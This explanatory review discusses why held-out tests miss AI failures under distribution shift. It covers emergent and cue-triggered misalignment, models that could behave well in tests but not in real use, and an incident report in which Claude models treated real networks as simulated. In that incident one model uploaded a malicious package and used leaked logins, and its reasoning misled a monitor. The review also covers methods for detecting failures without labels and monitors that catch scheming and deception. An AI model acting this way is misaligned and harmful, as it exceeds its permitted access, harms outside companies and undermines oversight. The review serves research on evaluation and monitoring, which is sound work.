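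In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) examined why a model learns to misbehave generally when misbehaving only in the trained domain would also fit the data. They found that a model can learn the narrow rule, but only with an extra training penalty based on a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. General misalignment reached a lower loss, was more robust to small changes to the model, and had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text. The inductive bias here favoured the rule that did more damage outside the training distribution. This bears on the main reply to the disagreement bound, which is that learners' inductive biases rule out most of the strange rules that fit the data.

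### How much depends on the data and the questions

Most studies of emergent misalignment have used small sets of questions, often the eight from the original experiment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out any item from the same subject area as the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift is

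Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left parts of it untouched, which may explain why almost nothing changed. Each model was fine-tuned only once on each dataset, so the figures do not measure variation between random seeds.

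The usual eight questions gave a fair idea of how much a model had changed overall (rank correlation 0.84), but a poor idea of what had changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on one set of wrong mathematics answers also produced a rate of 0.00, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. A developer who knew about emergent misalignment and asked the eight questions could still have missed both shifts.

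Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more at risk. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared 12 models and found that larger ones were more susceptible, with consistent effects above 200 billion parameters but not below 70 billion. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size, and their most affected model has only 14 billion parameters. The stage of pretraining also matters. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code training made some saved versions of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer.

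Even so, the effect follows a pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Format mattered as well as content. Rewriting medical advice as code, or code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

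The same paper shows how unstable a single measurement can be. Adding one or a few random pieces of text to the end of a question left its meaning largely unchanged, but the harmfulness scores of the answers had an average spread of 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Another language model assigned these scores, which agreed only moderately with a person's (correlation about 0.6).

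### Misbehaviour tied to a cue

If misalignment is strongest near the training data, a model might look safe on general questions but misbehave when a question resembles that data. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Asking how to make quick money in the maritime industry, rather than in general, raised the rate from zero to 4.3%.

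The researchers then mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave fewer than 0.4% misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt also told it to write the answer inside a Python template, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% code in the data, the rate with the template was still 22.3%. Training on up to 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not remove the misalignment on prompts with cues like this. GPT-4.1, at least, was also misaligned on such prompts after training on the teaching examples that had seemed harmless in the original study.

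A held-out test drawn from the mixed data would contain coding requests and ordinary conversations, and the model would answer both much as it did in training. The failure appears when an ordinary question is written in a coding format, a combination missing from the mixed data.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that three families of models learned to confine misalignment to prompts with a particular cue even when every training example was harmful. Models may therefore not need good data mixed into their training to learn to behave differently with and without the cue.

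### Two policies behind one score

In these experiments, nobody knew in advance which rule the model would learn. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* instead builds models with known rules and observes which of those rules further training brings out.

A policy gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x, and a conditional policy behaves differently for different kinds of prompt. The study treats a model as a mixture of N such policies:

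π_w(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y|x),

where the weights w₁ to w_N add up to 1. Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks. The model's average reward is then R = w₁r₁ + … + w_Nr_N. In the simplest version, reinforcement learning changes only the weights. Each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), where ηᵢ is an adjustable number, and training changes that number at the rate

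wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Policies with above-average reward gain weight relative to those below average. If two policies start with equal weights and earn 0.6 and 0, the average reward R is 0.3, so the weight η rises at a rate of 0.15 for the first and falls at the same rate for the second. The study proves that, in the long run, every policy that earns less than the best one loses all its weight. The formula does not include a policy's behaviour on other tasks, so training does not favour policies that also behave well on them.

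For the main experiment, the researchers took 375 easy science questions and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small model, Gemma 3 1B, two policies. One, called Alice, answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B. The other, called Bob, does the reverse. Each response begins with the name of the active policy. After this stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

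The second stage was reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, which rewarded correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on held-out questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65. On the same questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed for either label.

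The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning for this model and three others, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Trained label, before | Trained label, after | Other label, before | Other label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% | 63.0% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% | 79.1% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% | 91.8% | 44.3% | 0.0% |

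A held-out test would clearly reveal the collapse on B if its questions came from the fine-tuning stage, which includes both labels. If they came from the reinforcement-learning stage, which includes only label A, a test of any size would show only improvement.

The explicit labels were not essential. One variation replaced them with two different tests, science and reading comprehension. Training on reading raised reading accuracy from 17.2% to 34.3% and cut science accuracy from 36.5% to zero. In another variation, the policies had no names and differed in whether the model reasoned in English or Chinese. Rewarding correct answers to questions with one label made the model reason in the language of the policy that answered them, and accuracy on questions with the other label fell from 55% to 11%.

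In a version with dates, the researchers labelled questions with the years 2024 to 2027 and taught the model three policies, each of which was to answer questions up to a certain year and refuse later ones. Training on 2025 questions fixed the refusals for that year, and training on 2026 questions did the same for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A test drawn from the latest year's use would have shown success after each update, just before the model failed on the next year's questions.

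The researchers call their set-up deliberately simple and say that it may not resemble natural failures. They had taught the model to refuse, and in most experiments they gave it an unmistakable cue. They also found it hard to make several parts of the experiment more natural at once. The result proves that held-out accuracy can rise while a model fails completely elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training gives a model policies that could cause such failures.

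### Why a test has to be safe

Even if testers put every label into the test, some AI safety researchers argue that one difference between testing and use will always remain. Testers have to limit what an untrusted model can affect so that the test is safe, but a model in real use must be able to affect things to be useful. A capable enough model might recognise this difference, however realistic the test is in other respects. It could then pass by behaving well in tests, even if it behaved badly when its actions had real consequences.

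In the disagreement bound, let D be the situations in which a model could do serious harm. A trustworthy model and one that misbehaves only in D will get the same score on any test that excludes D. Developers who lack dark photographs can take some, but collecting examples from D risks the harm that the test is supposed to rule out.

One reply is that a difference between tests and real use matters only if the model can detect it. Testers could measure how well a particular model tells the two apart, and improve the tests until it can't. But measuring this directly requires observing the model in real use, which is impossible before release. Testers can instead create two kinds of test, one made to look like real use, and check whether the model treats them differently. If it can't tell them apart, and they are easier to tell apart than tests and real use, that is some evidence that it can't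 recognise real use either. Testers would still have to argue that the two kinds of test are easier to tell apart, which requires knowing what distinguishes real use from tests.

Another reply is that much of what models do is harmless until a person acts on it. A chat message is the same text whether or not anyone reads it, so testers can safely replay real conversations. GPT-5.2's replayed conversations looked about as much like tests as its real ones did. This answers the argument fairly well for conversation, but less convincingly for agents, whose actions can take effect at once and whose tools testers have to simulate.

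Because consequences also vary in degree, developers can give a model a little access, watch what it does and then give it more. Each step provides evidence from slightly more consequential use. The model's behaviour at the highest stakes remains untested until it faces them, but the difference between those stakes and the ones already tested is smaller.

The argument shows that a conditional model would pass a test on held-out training data, but not whether training ever produces such a model. The experiments with labels show that reinforcement learning can select a conditional policy the model already has. The experiments with fish recipes show that conditional behaviour can arise without anyone teaching it directly. In both sets of experiments, the behaviour depended on a cue other than whether an action had real consequences.

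### A real network taken for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open.

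In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a real company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the internet it could see was simulated.

To test whether Mythos 5 could tell that the systems in the incident were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly read the evidence that way at only about 1% of its steps. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise a real system, just as the Alice and Bob model had the science knowledge, but this ability hardly affected its actions.

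The researchers also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. Only a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which targets were allowed stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

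Claude Opus 4.7 failed in a different way, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

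The safe-test argument concerns a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. In these incidents, Mythos 5 instead acted harmfully while describing real systems as a test. Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed, since many of the model's training tasks take place in simulations. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website was fake. Held-out tasks from the same source would also have been simulated, so they could not have shown what the model would do when that excuse was false.

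Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution among the permitted targets. When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written, this time correctly, that some part of its surroundings was fake. The exercise therefore cannot show how many of those runs would have ended differently on a real network.

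The model's reasoning also misled an automatic monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

### Ordinary and constructed models

The clearest demonstrations come from models that researchers altered on purpose, such as those trained to refuse in the conditional-policies study. Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, but they point out that any bad examples in a developer's training data would also be mixed with a lot of good data.

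Some evidence comes from ordinary development. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found only after release that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills had made the model more dishonest. The data looked like ordinary training material, and nobody had designed it to have that effect.

Ye and colleagues used automated search to see how many such datasets could exist. They found 6,575, each made up of about 150 prompts and answers that look ordinary but make a model more likely to show one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets had the same effect on larger models and on models from other families. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of 64 datasets and tried to pick the behaviour each would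 cause. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

The harmful datasets came from a deliberate search, so their large number does not show that such datasets are common. A dataset could also qualify with a fairly small effect, provided the behaviour was clearly above the model's usual rate and appeared in at least three answers. The collection is little evidence of how likely a developer is to create such a dataset by accident, but it does make it less likely that the bird names and the insecure code were isolated cases.

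The Anthropic incidents involved production models as well as research versions, but the conditions were unusual. The models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary users. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other internal work and found no further cases as severe, and no attempt to hide evidence or escape oversight. The incidents are good evidence that a production model can discount signs that its situation is real. The possibility that a model behaves well in tests in order to misbehave later gets no support from these incidents, and so far rests on an argument and constructed examples.

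Anthropic's account of how it chose Mythos 5 shows how tests can miss a more ordinary failure. The company trained two versions of the model, but only one was trained on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when a task was impossible. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

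## Estimating failures without labelled data from the new setting

Labels often arrive long after the inputs. A bank finds out whether a borrower defaults only months after it makes the loan, and a shop may not learn that its assistant wrongly approved a refund until someone audits the payments. In the meantime, the developer has a labelled held-out test set from P and a growing collection of unlabelled inputs from Q. Developers can use several methods to estimate failures from this data, each of which relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels.

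### Reweighting the held-out test

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of bright photographs and 60% of dark ones. Dark photographs make up 1% of the held-out test, so its accuracy there is 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 60% = 94.65%. In use, 30% of the photographs are dark. A developer can measure that share without labelling anything and calculate the expected accuracy as 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%. The developer can therefore predict a drop of about ten points using only the labelled held-out data and unlabelled photographs from the new setting.

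To generalise this, the developer gives each test item a weight α(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how common that kind of input is in use divided by how common it is in the test. A dark photograph has a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and a bright one has a weight of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The error on Q is then a weighted average over P:

R_Q(f) = E_P[α(x) × ℓ(x, y)],

where E_P is the average over draws from P, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

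The reweighted estimate is much less precise than the held-out score. A test of 10,000 photographs contains only about 100 dark ones, so the measured accuracy on dark photographs is uncertain by about ten points either way. Dark photographs make up 30% of those in use, so the reweighted estimate of 84.5% is uncertain by about three points either way, compared with 0.4 for the held-out score. If the test contained no dark photographs, the overlap condition would fail and reweighting would be impossible, because the weight would be 0.30/0, which is undefined. The condition fails in the same way in the experiment with conditional policies, where the reinforcement-learning data contained no questions labelled B.

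Reweighting estimates the size of a failure, which is the second of the four senses of detecting one. But someone has to choose to measure brightness, and the dark photographs in the test have to resemble those in use. If the dark test photographs were taken at dusk and the new ones at midnight, the estimate of 60% may be far too optimistic.

### One observed shift with two possible causes

Even when a developer measures the right quantity, the measurement may not show why that quantity changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They lowered recorded activity in two ways. One was to increase the share of customers who rarely used the service. The other was to imitate a database fault that set recorded activity to zero for half the customers,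 although their real behaviour was unchanged.

The table shows how far three estimates were from the model's true F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cancellations and false alarms. Optimal transport, the third method, pairs each new record with a labelled old record and reuses that record's label.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
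| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database lost activity records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when customers' behaviour had changed. When the records were faulty, it was worse than making no adjustment, because it treated active customers with missing records like inactive customers, who are more likely to cancel. Optimal transport assumes that the records are faulty, and it failed when behaviour had changed. The recorded activity alone does not show which method to use, so Leest and colleagues also monitor the software that produces the records. A support assistant's developers could face the same problem if messages suddenly became shorter, because customers might be writing less or a fault might be cutting their messages off.

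### What the text leaves out

Reweighting text is harder than reweighting photographs by brightness. Nearly every message is unique, so a developer cannot count how often each one occurs in P and in Q. Methods for text therefore convert each message x into a list of numbers, called a representation and written h(x), and estimate the weights from h(x).

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this can lose a relevant fact in two ways. The fact may lie outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, or the representation may omit a fact that a human reader would see in the text.

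The standard estimate they examine adds a second model, g, which predicts from the representation how large the first model's loss will be:

estimated loss on Q = E_Q[g(h(x))] + E_P[α(h(x)) × (ℓ − g(h(x)))].

The first term is the average predicted loss on the unlabelled new texts. The second corrects it by the weighted average of g's errors on the labelled old texts. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right if either the weights or the predictions are right. When the representation lacks a relevant fact, both can be wrong. Lin and colleagues adapt a result from causal statistics to limit the resulting error:

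|estimated loss − true loss on Q| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The symbols have these meanings:

- σ² is the average squared difference between the actual loss and g's prediction on P.
- ν² is the average squared weight on P. It equals 1 if the two sets of texts look identical, and is about 9.5 in the example of the dark photographs.
- C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted facts would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which the average squared weight would grow if the weights took the omitted facts into account.
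- ρ is the strength of the correlation between the two corrections that the omitted facts would make, one to the predicted loss and one to the weight. If the facts that raise the loss did not become more or less common, ρ is 0 and omitting them does no harm.

The paper defines ρ as a squared correlation and then squares it again in the bound, which would make the bound too small. The algebra requires the ordinary correlation.

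The refund assistant shows how the bound works. Suppose the shop allows 30 days for ordinary goods but only 14 for sale goods, and neither the message nor the assistant's instructions show which kind the customer bought. All the requests arrive between 15 and 30 days after delivery, and the assistant approves every one. Sale goods make up 10% of requests in the held-out test and 50% in use after a big sale. The messages read the same as before, so every weight is 1 and the estimated error stays at 10%, while the true error is 50%.

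In this case σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 and ν is 1. Knowing which goods were on sale would explain all the errors, so C_Y and ρ are both 1. The correct weights would be 5 for sale goods and about 0.56 for the rest. Their average square is 2.78, so C_D is √(2.78 − 1), or about 1.33. The product is 0.4, which equals the 40 percentage points that the estimate missed.

The shop could calculate σ and ν from its data, but not the other three numbers. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values for these by deliberately hiding some known features and measuring how much the results change. This assumes that the unknown facts matter about as much as the hidden ones, and the shop would have found nothing in its messages to suggest a value as high as 1.33. The method gives an upper limit on the size of a failure, but the limit's reliability depends on someone's guess about what the data omit.

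In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues estimated GPT-4.1's performance on two altered versions of MATH, a set of competition problems. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed for the solution. The doubly robust estimate overestimated performance on both, and by more on the version with changed logic. They then used the true results to work out how much influence the omitted facts must have had, and found that it was much greater for that version.

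The researchers repeated the analysis with several other representations, including BERT's and simple word lists. For most of them, ν² was close to 1 even when the problems' logic had changed, so the new problems looked almost the same as the old ones. GPT-4.1's own representation separated the two sets more clearly and left less to be explained by omitted facts. The researchers also expected GPT-4.1 to have trained on MATH but not on the altered problems. A problem's text does not show whether a model has seen it before, so contamination can itself be an omitted fact.

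Lin and colleagues also trained small models to do well under the worst case that the bound allows. The best assumed value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for judging the mood of sentences, where the writer's intention had shifted, and about 0.06 for recognising hate speech on a different website. Much higher values made the models worse. Because the best value differed more than tenfold between these two text datasets, no default would be safe.

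### Agreement between models

Another approach compares the answers of several models to the same unlabelled inputs. Accuracy under shift often follows a line, as described earlier, but fitting that line requires labels from Q. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that, for neural networks, the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer tends to follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. The method has four steps:

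1. Take at least three models and measure their accuracy on the labelled held-out test.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two models agree on held-out inputs and on unlabelled inputs from Q.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line to them.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use its slope and intercept to convert each model's held-out accuracy into an estimate for Q.

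For example, if pairs of models agree on 84% of held-out inputs and 65% of inputs from Q, agreement falls by about 0.6 on the probit scale. With a slope of 1, a model with 90% held-out accuracy would have an estimated accuracy of about 75% on Q.

On eight image shifts where the relation was strong, a refined version of this method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, and the error was about two points or less on seven of them. Where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either, so a developer can check for a weak relation without any labels. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from a new hospital, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, and the estimates were off by 5.5 points. The models need not be independent. Versions saved during a single training run gave errors of 2.2 points on a reconstruction of the CIFAR-10 test and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

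For large pretrained models, the result depends on how developers make the models differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of fine-tuning one base model repeatedly: with new random starting values in the final layer, with the data in a new order, or with a different sample of the data. Only new starting values reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the models still agreed too often under shift, so their agreement understated the fall in accuracy.

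The paper also combines models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The table shows the agreement method's error as a percentage of the true score, so a 10% error on a true score of 70% would be seven points. The comparison method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out answers above it equals the held-out accuracy, then counts the answers above that threshold in the new data to estimate accuracy there.

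| Training data | New data | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | Amazon reviews | 3.6% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | Reddit posts | 3.6% | 19.1% |
| SQuAD | New Wikipedia articles | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| MNLI, sentence inference | SNLI | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures with Gaussian noise | 65.6% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet | Pictures with glass blur | 74.2% | 16.0% |

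The agreement method did well on text but failed badly on some corrupted pictures. The researchers' rule was to trust it only where the R² for agreement exceeded 0.95, which excludes the last two rows. The rule leaves little margin, since the estimates for one set of blurred pictures were off by 66% with an R² of 0.93. The researchers also found that the method did not work for models used without fine-tuning, and they did not test it on long written answers, although people mostly use chatbots under these conditions.

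### When models are wrong together

Agreement can reveal a failure only if the models fail in different ways. The 100 copies of BERT averaged 1% accuracy on passive sentences in HANS, so two copies must have agreed on at least 98% of them on average. They agreed on 93% of ordinary held-out pairs, so agreement rose while accuracy fell from about 84% to 1%. The rise is partly due to HANS having two possible answers instead of three. The copies had different starting values in the final layer, the kind of variation that worked best in the fine-tuning experiments. The check for a straight line might have warned the developer, but the agreement rate would have wrongly suggested that accuracy had risen. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the same danger in general terms.

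Newer language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one large collection of results, every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected by chance when both were wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

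These results do not refute agreement on the line, which compares agreement on Q with agreement on P. The comparison can still work if models share errors to the same degree in both settings. It fails when a shift leads all the models to the same wrong answer, for example because they rely on the same shortcut.

Agreement may be safer for ranking models than for measuring their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance under shift, reports rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 between agreement and accuracy on two image shifts where the models' confidence had become unreliable. Agreement can also help judge single answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, when the language of mathematics questions changed, confidence scores based on agreement differed from actual accuracy by an average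 of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own probabilities, although the method's formal guarantee no longer holds under such a shift.

A few labelled examples may rank models better than any of these unlabelled methods. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) used ten labelled examples from the new setting to predict which of two models would do better there. On three artificial classification tasks, they were right 90% to 95% of the time. Predictions based on the models' average confidence were right 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had trained the models to differ, and some pairs had large differences in performance, which made them easier to rank. Ten examples would be nearly useless for measuring the size of a failure, since an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error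 of 15 percentage points.

### Evidence from inside the model

If researchers understand the method a model uses to get an answer right, they can check whether it still uses that method on a new input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, which a model can solve by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results.

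The researchers first located the part of the model's internal activity that carries such an intermediate result by copying activity from one question into another and checking that the answer changed as the method required. They then used a technique they call counterfactual simulation to assess the model's answer to a new question. They copied the same part of the activity from the new question into the model's processing of several questions it had already answered correctly. If the answers to those questions changed as expected, they took this as a sign that the model's answer to the new question was correct.

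They tested it on ten shifts, two for each task. Each shift kept the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows six of the shifts, with the best score from the model's own output probabilities for comparison.

| Task | Shift | Model's accuracy | Output probabilities | Counterfactual simulation |
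|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within limits | Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which person a sentence refers to | Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts | Another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Recalling facts | Different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
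| Following an instruction | Reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts. Its advantage was largest on tasks with a simple, known method but small on exam questions, where researchers know little about how the model reaches its answers beyond how it handles the multiple-choice format.

In-distribution data can therefore reveal more than a model's score. Some internal signals that predicted correctness on familiar inputs stopped doing so under shift, but those that the model used to reach its answers mostly remained predictive. Of the methods so far, using these signals comes closest to predicting which inputs will fail. But it requires access to the model's internals, labelled examples from P and a task that researchers can at least partly describe how to solve. It also assumes that the correct way to do the task stays the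 same, so it would not detect that a shop had changed its refund policy.

The scores do not translate directly into an error rate on Q. Huang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but only 8% of the answers to the reworded instructions were wrong. When failures are that rare, a method that ranks answers fairly well can still flag many right answers as wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

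A simpler aim is to detect inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the model fails on them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps automatic monitors catch new kinds of misbehaviour. Because existing monitors have trained on huge safety datasets, the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD.

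The basic monitor is a guard model, which estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with two detectors of unfamiliar input. One measures perplexity, or how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance,

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the guard model's internal activity for the conversation, μ is its average over safe training conversations and Σ describes how that activity normally varies. A deviation counts for more in a direction where safe conversations vary little. The combined score adds a multiple of the unfamiliarity score to the guard model's score.

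The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that monitors based on Gemma 2 9B caught. The researchers set the threshold so that each monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
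| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid oversight | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

The guard model's held-out score of 90.8% did not predict that it would catch almost no insecure code or deception about tools. Adding both detectors raised the paper's reported average from 38.8% to 45.7%, but this average includes the familiar conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and an added detector did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger without one.

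The detectors missed some failures because little in the conversation was unusual. For example, a false claim that a tool has worked may take up only a few words, which perplexity averages with the rest of the text. Feng and colleagues also tried training on more kinds of failure. When they added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested on the seventh, this clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming, but made little difference to most of the others.

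Unfamiliar input is often harmless. The guard model flagged none of a set of safe conversations translated into Swahili, but it flagged 98.4% of them when the Mahalanobis distance was added. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's data cut this to 7.6% without lowering the share of misbehaviour caught. Developers can therefore remove most false alarms of this kind with a few examples, once someone has checked that the conversations are safe. That checking takes work, because at the 1% threshold a service with ten million familiar, safe conversations a day would still have 100,000 of them flagged.

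These detectors provide detection in the fourth sense, because they pick out individual inputs for someone to examine, but they do not measure an error rate. They can also warn a developer that the overlap condition has failed and the held-out score no longer applies. They depend on dangerous inputs differing from the training data in the features they measure. They would therefore miss the change in the shop's refund policy, which does not change customers' messages.
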